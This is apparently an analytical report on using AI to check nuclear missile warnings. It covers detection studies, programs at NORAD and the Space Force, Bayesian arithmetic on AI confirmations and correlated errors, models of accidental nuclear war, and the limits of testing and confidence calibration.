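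Researchers have tested similar methods on infrared data outside the military. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli, 2026) compares a classifier trained on images from American weather satellites with the fire-detection product already in service. Across five regions, the classifier's F1 score was 0.16 to 0.38 higher. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are real with the share of real fires detected. Of 51 past fires, the classifier found 26 before both the existing product and a second satellite instrument did, and the existing product was first for six.

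Detecting a fire is like detecting a launch in that a program must find a small, distant heat source against a varied background. But fires can burn for hours or days, stay roughly in place, and aren't designed to escape detection. They also occur in large numbers every year, so researchers have plenty of examples. Part of the improvement also comes from the comparison with a weak existing product, which found only about 3% of fires at night.

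Small, faint targets resemble a distant missile more closely. *FSGNet* (2026) compares programs for finding them on three public sets of infrared images. Those that used deep learning, a form of machine learning with many-layered networks, gave far fewer false alarms than older methods in most scenes. But in one difficult scene, only two of the programs found every target, and one of those two produced many false alarms elsewhere, especially when the targets were faint.

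False-alarm rates from such studies can look much lower than they would in operation. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) defines the rate as the share of all pixels that a program wrongly marks as a target, and reports it in millionths. At a rate of ten per million, a program checking a million-pixel image every second would wrongly mark 36,000 pixels an hour. Software that required a steady track over several images would remove most of these errors, but the per-pixel rate is a poor guide to how often an operator would see a false track. The survey also lists programs that work in any type of scene as a goal for future research.

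None of these tests closely resembles a nuclear attack. The Space Force study used the most realistic data, but its records of real events can only come from tests, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars. They cannot include hundreds of nuclear missiles arriving while the attacker jams radars and strikes satellites. Developers fill such gaps with substitutes. The Air Force Research Laboratory uses synthetic data and scale models because they supply large amounts of data that real sensors cannot. An award listing on Inknowvation describes a project to remove harmless objects from missile-defence radar data, in which the contractor first demonstrated its method on a "surrogate problem". A simulated attack reflects its designers' ideas about how an enemy would behave, so a program that does well on it may not be ready for a real attack.

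### What is in use, in development or only sought

The Federation of American Scientists' memo says simpler forms of AI already operate in parts of American NC3, including early-warning sensors. It does not name the systems, and "simpler forms" could include the signature recognition of the 1970s. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

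Northrop Grumman's software, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is the clearest public example of AI for checking missile warnings. It grew out of an internal Space Systems Command competition, where Anita McCorvey's team won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. In September 2025, Space Operations Command announced that the warning squadron at Buckley had accepted new software for processing satellite data. According to the announcement, the new software will improve speed, accuracy and protection from cyberattack. The announcement does not mention machine learning, so it is not evidence that Northrop Grumman's software is in use.

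NORAD's Pathfinder programme is used to find threats in data that earlier software discarded. It combines military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for the commands that defend North America, according to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021). Defense Daily reported that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said the old methods had left about 98% of the data from one set of radars unanalysed. A single feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Host reported in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that the Air Force gave the software company a five-year contract for the programme worth up to $100 million.

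Pathfinder's best-known success came in a test on a past event. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft, through Washington's restricted airspace and landed outside the Capitol. The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021) reports that Pathfinder detected the gyrocopter when analysts ran the program on the recorded data. The result is encouraging, but the analysts knew there was something to find, and the account does not say how many birds and clouds the program would have flagged on an ordinary day. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that US forces there later used the algorithms to find drones in radar data that operators would normally discard as clutter.

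These reports concern aircraft and drones, not ballistic missiles. Still, Pathfinder could be relevant to nuclear warning, because the warning chain might never start if stealthy cruise missiles came in undetected. Pathfinder adds tracks to catch threats that the system has missed, whereas Northrop Grumman's filter removes tracks to reduce the operators' load. If NORAD used both methods on the same data, it would have to decide whether it was more worried about missing real threats or tracking false ones.

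The newest project is still only a request for proposals, issued in September 2026 by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks companies for AI software to combine data on space and missile threats, and does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which incoming missiles to target with scarce interceptors.

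The request covers most of the tasks described above. DIU wants software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and that can tell closely spaced objects apart. Three of its demands would matter for any system that checks warnings:

- **Confidence scores.** Each alert must carry one. A score helps an operator only if it is calibrated, so that alerts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.
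- **Provenance.** The software must record where its data came from. An operator could then see that two apparent confirmations came from the same satellite, or that a track came from a test file.
- **Speed.** Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

With the time limit, the operator's thinking would still be the slowest step, as it was in November 1979. Faster software would not shorten that step unless staff accepted its answer without checking it.

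DIU also wants the software to send results directly to other machines, and to work with an analyst in the loop, with a person only supervising, or with full automation. That range may suit missile defence, where a needless interceptor launch wastes a costly weapon. But it is wider than Strategic Command would allow for anything critical to the president's decision, where it has promised to keep a human in the loop. Companies must demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, so a successful demonstration would not by itself show how the software handles real warning data.

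Nuclear uses do not seem to be the Pentagon's main interest in AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though work continues on protecting NC3 from cyberattack. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI tools for intelligence analysis and decision support could shape how leaders interpret a warning even if no one installs AI in the warning system itself. The two views are compatible, since an intelligence summary made with AI can reach a nuclear adviser without any nuclear AI programme.

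### The case for AI, and a reply

Supporters first point to the volume of data. Stengel argued that better sensors are more sensitive and so produce more false tracks, which makes machine learning essential for the people who sort them. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and ICBMs, told a 2025 conference that speed was probably AI's most critical benefit because there would be so much data, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). VanHerck argued in GovernmentCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission With Rapid Distribution of Data* that faster analysis gives senior leaders more room to decide and more options for defence.

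Strategic Command's public case for AI is mostly about uses other than checking warning data. General Cotton told an audience in 2024 that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor". His examples were planning, processing surveillance data and knowing the status of his own forces. He wanted to offer options in minutes instead of hours when a president asked for a plan. Preparing options is a reasonable use of AI, but it begins after someone has decided that the threat is real. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has spoken more generally of turning a "data advantage" into a "decision advantage", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports.

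Neuman also warned that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data is corrupted, there is no way to know whether the output is right. He proposed keeping a person in the loop to make sure the data is correct. But he had just argued that the next generation of systems would produce too much data for people to handle unaided. A person who needs AI to read the data cannot easily verify it without another source, such as a separate sensor feed or a phone call to the radar site.

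Agahi accepts that AI may be effective at detecting launches but argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires an understanding of the political and military context, which AI may lack. In the Soviet training launch of March 1980, for example, sensors correctly detected the missiles but could not show why the submarine had fired them.

This reply applies less to the narrower tasks. A program that finds a faulty circuit, or shows that a hot spot is sunlight on a cloud, can expose a false alarm without assessing an adversary's motives. A longer track can also show where the missile will land, which is the most urgent question, whatever the launching state intended. Agahi's objection applies mainly to the fifth task, in which software uses tracks and intelligence reports to judge whether a country is attacking, because skill at recognising rockets is no evidence that a program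 can make that judgement.

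## How much a machine's confirmation should change the odds

When sensors report an attack and an AI program confirms it, the officer on duty needs to know how likely the attack now is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. It is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

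Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance of attack means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The prior is the probability of an attack before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of an attack, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

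### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the prior chance of an attack on any occasion is 1 in 100,000. The sensors report 99% of attacks, but they also report an attack on 0.1% of the occasions when there is none. The likelihood ratio of a report is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 by 990 gives about 1 to 101, so the chance that the attack is real is about 1%.

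Next, an AI program checks the report. It confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the sensors' errors, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. A ratio of 99 raises the chance of a real attack to only about 49%, even though two very accurate checks have agreed.

Now suppose that the AI shares a fault with the sensors, so that half of all false alarms mislead both. For example, neither can tell a sunlit cloud from an engine plume. The AI confirms all of those false alarms and 1% of the rest, or 50.5% of all false alarms. Its likelihood ratio drops to 0.99 ÷ 0.505, or about 2, so its confirmation raises the chance of a real attack from 1% to only about 2%.

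The table shows the same results as counts, for 100 million occasions.

| Result | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors report an attack | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| AI confirms, independent errors | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| AI confirms, shared fault | 980 | 50,499 | 2% |
| AI rejects, independent errors | 10 | 98,999 | 0.01% |
| AI rejects, shared fault | 10 | 49,500 | 0.02% |

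When the AI rejects a warning, the chance of a real attack falls from 1% to about 0.01% if the errors are independent, and to about 0.02% if they are not. The shared fault makes the AI agree with false alarms, so it rejects fewer of them, but its rejections are not much less reliable. A fault that made the AI miss real attacks, for example because its training examples did not include a new missile, would make its rejections less reliable.

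The AI wrongly rejects 1% of the real attacks that the sensors catch. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimistic argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. An AI that only checks the sensors' reports can't reduce missed attacks, because it may dismiss a real attack but can't find one that the sensors missed. To reduce missed attacks, it would have to examine data that the sensors' software had discarded.

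Silence can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply Bayes' rule to the days before Pearl Harbor, when American listeners stopped hearing the Japanese carriers' radios. A fleet on its way to attack Hawaii was likely to keep radio silence, so the silence should have made such an attack seem more likely, but some analysts reported no sign of the fleet moving. The absence of missiles on Soviet radar in 1983 had a likelihood ratio of about 1 at first, and well below 1 once any missiles should have come into view.

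### Independence and accuracy

In the worked example, more accuracy would hardly help. Suppose developers made the AI perfect outside the shared fault, so that it confirmed every real attack and rejected every false alarm in the unaffected half. Its confirmation would still mean only about a 2% chance of attack. A much cruder program that confirmed 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, with independent errors, would give 8%. (It would also dismiss ten times as many real attacks, which is a serious drawback.)

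If a shared fault makes the AI confirm a fraction *s* of false alarms, the likelihood ratio of its confirmation is at most 1 ÷ *s*. If the AI in the example shared the sensors' fault in one of every hundred false alarms, its confirmation would raise the probability of a real attack to 33% instead of 49%. A developer who happened to test it only on the other 99 would miss the problem.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

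**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two checkers accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the more accurate checker errs only where the other one does, both accept a false claim 5% of the time, ten times as often.

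Their experiments also suggest that independence isn't all that matters. They had pairs drawn from 15 language models judge whether simple claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation.

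That result probably depends on how often the models were wrong. If two checkers each err 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the chance that both are wrong from 9% to about 15%. If each errs 1% of the time, the same correlation raises that chance from 0.01% to about 0.3%, a thirtyfold increase. Errors in missile warning have to be very rare, so correlation should matter much more there than it did in these experiments.

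Adding AI checkers may help less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. Repeating a check has the same weakness. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a program graded eight answers a model gave to the same question. The program's errors were so alike that the eight were worth about 1.7 independent samples.

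*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. A defence ministry that bought the two best programs available might therefore get two with similar blind spots. These studies show that evidence is needed before treating two systems' errors as independent. However, they all tested language models answering questions in text, so they cannot show how far a missile classifier's errors would overlap with a satellite's.

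Engineers have long had the same concern about backup systems. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, writes that redundant parts should fail as independently as possible, and that an outside event such as an earthquake can make them fail together. The chance that two checks both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. For an AI check, that second chance is its error rate on the sensors' false alarms, which may be far higher than its error rate on ordinary data.

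### The disputed prior

The results also depend heavily on the prior. If each occasion in the example lasted a day, a prior of 1 in 100,000 would mean one attack about every 270 years, a rate nobody can check against experience.

Officers who disagree about the prior probability of an attack can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose the sensors report an attack and an AI whose errors are independent of theirs confirms it. An officer who started from a prior of 1 in a million should put the chance of attack at about 9%, while one who started from 1 in 10,000 should put it at about 91%.

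*What Are the Odds* (2013) calls classical statistical methods "woefully inadequate" when data is so limited, and uses Bayesian reasoning instead. This lets analysts draw on other knowledge, but it doesn't remove disagreement. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) define probability as a degree of belief and warn that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

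An AI program that reports a probability has a prior built in, even if nobody chose it. If developers train it on equal numbers of real attacks and false alarms, its scores will reflect a prior that half of all warnings are real. Staff could correct for this if they knew the mix of training examples, but it would be easier if the program reported a likelihood ratio and people supplied the prior.

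A real attack is more likely during a crisis. Suppose its prior probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the sensors and the AI perform as before.

| Evidence | Calm (prior 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor report alone | 1% | 50% |
| AI confirms, independent errors | 49% | 99% |
| AI confirms, shared fault | 2% | 66% |
| AI rejects, independent errors | 0.01% | 1% |
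| AI rejects, shared fault | 0.02% | 2% |

In the crisis, the chance of attack after the AI rejects a sensor report is at least as high as the chance after a sensor report alone in calm times. With a shared fault, the AI's confirmation is nearly worthless, yet the chance of attack after it is 66%. Almost all of that is due to the crisis and the sensors, but an officer could easily attribute it to the AI.

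NORAD's Cold War rules had a rough equivalent of the prior. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites or radar, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Tension and one false alarm could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning. During a crisis, NORAD would also have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case it was sabotage. Because sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, this rule would have made false alarms more common during crises, when they were most dangerous.

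### Counting the same evidence twice

Under Bayes' rule, staff can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one represents new information. If the AI in the example only read the sensors' report and repeated it, its agreement should leave the chance of attack at 1%. If staff mistook that agreement for a second, independent sensor report and multiplied the odds by 990 again, they would get 91%.

This mistake is harder to notice with intelligence reports. An officer may already think an attack more likely because of reports that an adversary is dispersing its missiles. If the AI used the same reports in its assessment, an officer who raises the estimate again because of that assessment counts the reports twice. In the crisis example, intelligence multiplied the prior odds by about 100. Counting it again would raise the probability of an attack after a sensor report from 50% to 99%.

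Blum and Paté-Cornell avoid double counting by treating sources that depend on one another as a single source. When that source sends something new, they also reassess the credibility of what it sent before. The method is sound but laborious. Their Pearl Harbor example needed 103 probability judgements, more than half of them repeats, just to describe the Japanese fleet's possible targets and orders. A duty officer could not do this during an alarm, so someone would have to work out the dependencies beforehand.

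### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false warnings would lead to nuclear war. Marsh (1985) published NORAD's counts of its warning conferences in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
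|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

Conferences on possible threats became six times as frequent over the period. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not necessarily mean that the danger grew.

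Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms, about one a year, and compared two launch policies. Under "launch on warning", a president could fire on a report from one kind of sensor. Under "launch under attack", which Marsh defines more narrowly than most writers, both infrared satellites and radar must first indicate an attack. With launch on warning, the average wait for an accidental nuclear war could be as short as one year. This is a lower bound because an alarm would lead to war only if it lasted long enough to convince the president.

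Under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken launch requires two false alarms to overlap. Marsh allowed 30 minutes for an ICBM's flight and three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance that a second follows in time is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. The expected wait for an overlap is then about 19,500 years, or 58,400 years for submarine missiles, where the window is nine minutes. Marsh thought even these waits were too short, because the calculation also counts overlaps between false alarms from the same kind of sensor.

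The long waits depend almost entirely on the assumption that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would happen about once a century. The history also fits the assumption poorly, since the same faulty equipment caused alarms on 3 and 6 June 1980. Marsh writes that the sensor site detected no launch in all six cases, which is hard to reconcile with the falling rocket body of October 1979 and the Soviet training launch of March 1980, when sensors detected real objects. Marsh also made a small error in the false-alarm rate, calculating it over six years although the table covers seven.

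Using NORAD's data, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a far more alarming result in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They concluded that under launch on warning, about half of long crises would produce a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had objected to earlier work by two of them because it counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Their result differs from Marsh's 19,500 years because they made different assumptions about launch policy, tension and what counts as a false alarm. Most models also leave out the danger of being unable to respond to a real strike. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, provide a method that estimates both this risk and the chance of an accidental strike.

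Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail. In the simplest branch, staff refer a false alarm to the country's leader, who decides to launch. Other branches cover alarms that staff cannot resolve in time during a crisis, and nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country.

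They took false-alarm rates from the counts for 1977–1983 and applied them to both countries. They assumed that the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis was between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges and calculated the risk for each.

| Assumption | Mean yearly risk | Median yearly risk | 90% range |
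|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02%–7% |
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001%–5% |

The width of the ranges is more informative than the averages. In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The least certain input is how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

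They checked the model against the absence of any such war in 37 years. This is a weak test, because that absence would be surprising only if the yearly risk were above about 8%. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of 37 years without a war would be 47%. They acknowledge that their false-alarm data is decades old and that Russia's rates may differ. They think they probably overestimated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, but may have underestimated the total risk by leaving out other ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

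If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% because leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm. Fewer false alarms would also reduce the risk, but less than proportionally. This is partly an artefact of the method, which uses past alarms that ended safely as evidence that the next one will too, so fewer alarms provide less of that evidence.

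Later work has not settled the numbers. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collected 60 historical incidents as a first step towards estimating the risk of nuclear war from all causes. RAND, a research organisation, noted that the United States did not appear to consistently use any one method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Neither Marsh nor Barrett and colleagues included an AI check, but the worked example suggests how such a check would change the fault tree. Suppose leaders considered launching only if the AI confirmed the alarm. If the errors were independent, the AI would confirm 1% of false alarms and cut the risk from them a hundredfold. If the fault were shared, it would confirm 50.5% of them and cut the risk by only about half. That benefit would disappear if the AI's confirmation also made leaders twice as willing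 to launch.

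## Why operators can rarely tell whether the machine is right

The value of an AI program's confirmation depends on how often the program is wrong. The worked examples assumed error rates, but nobody can measure the real rates for a large nuclear attack, because no such attack has ever happened. In a January 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, asked what training data could exist for nuclear war.

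Developers have to supplement recordings of tests and other launches with synthetic data, or computer-generated records. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists and concluded that AI could not deliver the hoped-for gains in warning confidence without synthetic data. One interviewee urged great care in validating it for such a consequential task.

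*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), a primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists rules-based, agent-based and deep-learning methods of making synthetic data. In rules-based methods, engineers write down the physics, such as how a plume's brightness changes as a missile climbs, and the computer varies the details. Agent-based methods simulate many actors and record what they do. In deep learning, a network trained on real examples produces new ones that resemble them. None of these methods adds facts about a real attack, because even the network can only imitate launches that were not attacks.

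Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate* warns that synthetic examples can also be too clean or too easy to separate, so that a model learns the wrong boundary between categories and then fails on noisy, overlapping real data. A program trained only on perfect simulated plumes might do badly with a real one half hidden by cloud.

### When conditions change

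A program's years of accurate results are a poor guide to whether it is right once conditions change. New missiles can change those conditions, and so can a replacement satellite, which might record the same plume with different brightness and noise. In a war, hundreds of launches could produce crossing tracks, debris and overloaded data links, which the program would rarely have processed in peacetime.

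Scharre was especially worried about a program that performs well in peacetime, so that operators learn to rely on it, and then fails in a crisis. He also said that AI cannot adapt to novelty, which is too strong as a general claim. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report that a language model solved nine open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. But a proof-checking program could confirm those solutions, and a duty officer has no comparable way to check a missile warning.

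Some evidence from finance suggests that language models become less accurate when they have more documents to search. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, the models were right between 82.9% and 89.4% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the range fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%. On questions that required five linked look-ups, the range was 38–71%. Sánchez cautions that several of the conclusions are sensitive to the grading method. Searching text files is only loosely similar to sorting missile tracks, but it is quite close to combining tracks with intelligence reports, and a crisis would produce many more of those reports.

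### Three million trials without a failure

Engineers could try to show by testing that a program almost never fails. If it fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, they need enough trials that a program failing at that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

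**n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. By the same rule, engineers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a program's failure rate is below one in a million. If the program fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

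The table shows how long it would take to collect that many real recordings at the Space Force's reported rate of five or six real missile events a month, out of about 6,500 potential ones.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time to collect as many false tracks | Time to collect as many real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1–2 days | 4–5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 weeks | 45 years |
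| 1 in a million | 3 million | 38 years | 45,000 years |

The last column may be too pessimistic, since staff at Buckley seem to see more launches than this. But even at 20 launches on each of three daily shifts, observing three million would take about 137 years, and none of them would be a nuclear attack. Engineers can therefore learn much more about how often a program accepts false tracks than about how often it misses real missiles.

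False alarms serious enough to reach senior officers are even rarer than real launches. NORAD held six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983. If a program had correctly rejected the alarms behind all six, engineers could be 95% confident only that it would wrongly confirm fewer than about 39% of similar alarms. The worked examples assumed that an independent AI check would confirm 1% of false alarms, and engineers would need about 300 serious alarms to demonstrate that rate.

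The trials also have to be independent. A ten-minute recording at ten frames a second has 6,000 frames, but if they all show the same launch in the same weather, a program that is right about one will probably be right about the rest. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection with laser sensors, allows a whole recorded sequence to count as one trial. It also applies the minimum number of trials to each condition separately. For missile warning, the conditions might include each type of missile, each satellite, and day and night, so the total number of trials needed would grow quickly.

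*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses the same limit as a likelihood ratio. The paper covers tests for harmful output from AI models, but the arithmetic is general. Suppose a program's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and both seem equally likely. After 520 trials without a failure, the chance that the worse rate is correct falls only from 50% to about 44%.

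Testers can learn much more from cases they design to expose a particular fault. Suppose a faulty program would fail such a case 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. By Kaur's formula, one pass shifts the odds ninefold in favour of the sound program. It would take about 4,400 ordinary trials to shift the odds that much in the comparison between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. An engineer who suspects that a program mistakes sunlit clouds for missile plumes can therefore test for this with fairly few trials, but ruling out faults that nobody has thought of is much harder.

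### What simulated trials can prove

Computers can run simulated trials quickly. At a tenth of a second each, three million would take about three and a half days.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli show that the time needed to demonstrate a system's reliability depends heavily on how often it receives inputs. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure be one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. For a flight-control system, which handles about ten inputs a second, demonstrating this on a single unit would take about 1.14 million years. For a system that handles one input a day, it would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that staff consult only during alarms is more like the second system, so computing time is not the main obstacle to testing it.

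The main obstacle is making the simulator realistic. Suppose it reproduces everything the sensors might record except for one effect, which occurs on one occasion in 1,000, and the program fails half the time that effect occurs. The program could pass all three million simulated trials and still have a real failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit. More trials on the same simulator would never reveal the fault. If developers also trained the program on that simulator, it might learn the simulator's quirks and perform better in tests than in operation.

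Even realistic test cases can mislead if they appear in the wrong proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution found in real use. Nobody knows the right proportions for nuclear warning in a crisis. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

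Mathematical proof can replace some test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about three billion runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If engineers could prove that a program was correct for all but one in every 1,000 inputs, they would only need to sample the remaining inputs, which would take about three million runs. However, a proof requires an exact definition of the right answer. Engineers can write that definition for a program that compares the missile counts on two displays, but not for one that judges whether a heat source looks like a missile, because they would have to specify every reading a real missile could produce.

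### What a confidence score is worth

A program could help by reporting a confidence score with each warning, but only if its scores are calibrated. Suppose it gives 100 warnings a confidence of 90%, but only 60 are real. An officer who trusts these overconfident scores will expect 10 false alarms when there are 40.

A program's probability estimates can be badly wrong and still rank cases well. Khaitan and colleagues asked their model to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each one. On the 87 problems that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Even so, when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Part of the overconfidence may come from letting the model choose the problems, since it would have picked many whose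 chances it had overestimated. Estimates like these could help an analyst decide which of many tracks to examine first, but they would be dangerous for a president considering a single warning, who needs to know the actual probability.

A classifier's confidence is least reliable when the input is unfamiliar. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, then tested them on subtypes they had never seen. A missile classifier given data on a new type of missile would be in roughly the same position. On 26 categories of non-living things, the accuracy of one standard network fell from 84% to 45%, but its average confidence fell only from 88% to 72%. Across most of their datasets, accuracy fell by 29–40 percentage points and confidence by 7–16.

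Accuracy fell by only 7–13 points on a wildlife dataset with more than 3,000 species in the training images. More variety in training probably helps, but developers can't collect data on thousands of types of ballistic missile.

Su and colleagues also damaged familiar images with effects such as noise and blur. When the damage reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did, confidence fell by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the new subtypes. A program's confidence might therefore drop noticeably when a sensor is degraded, but not when the sensor has a clear view of an unfamiliar missile. Adjusting the confidence scores with familiar subtypes reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it, and standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged the new subtypes only weakly.

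Language models can state their confidence as a number, but models with the same stated confidence can differ greatly in accuracy. In a chart-reading test that Sánchez ran, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy when models trained to follow instructions gave long answers to science questions. Developers can add a separate program to estimate whether an answer is right. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that such programs can improve calibration on familiar tasks, but that the improvement does not reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones, where an officer would need it most.

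### Source links and stated reasoning

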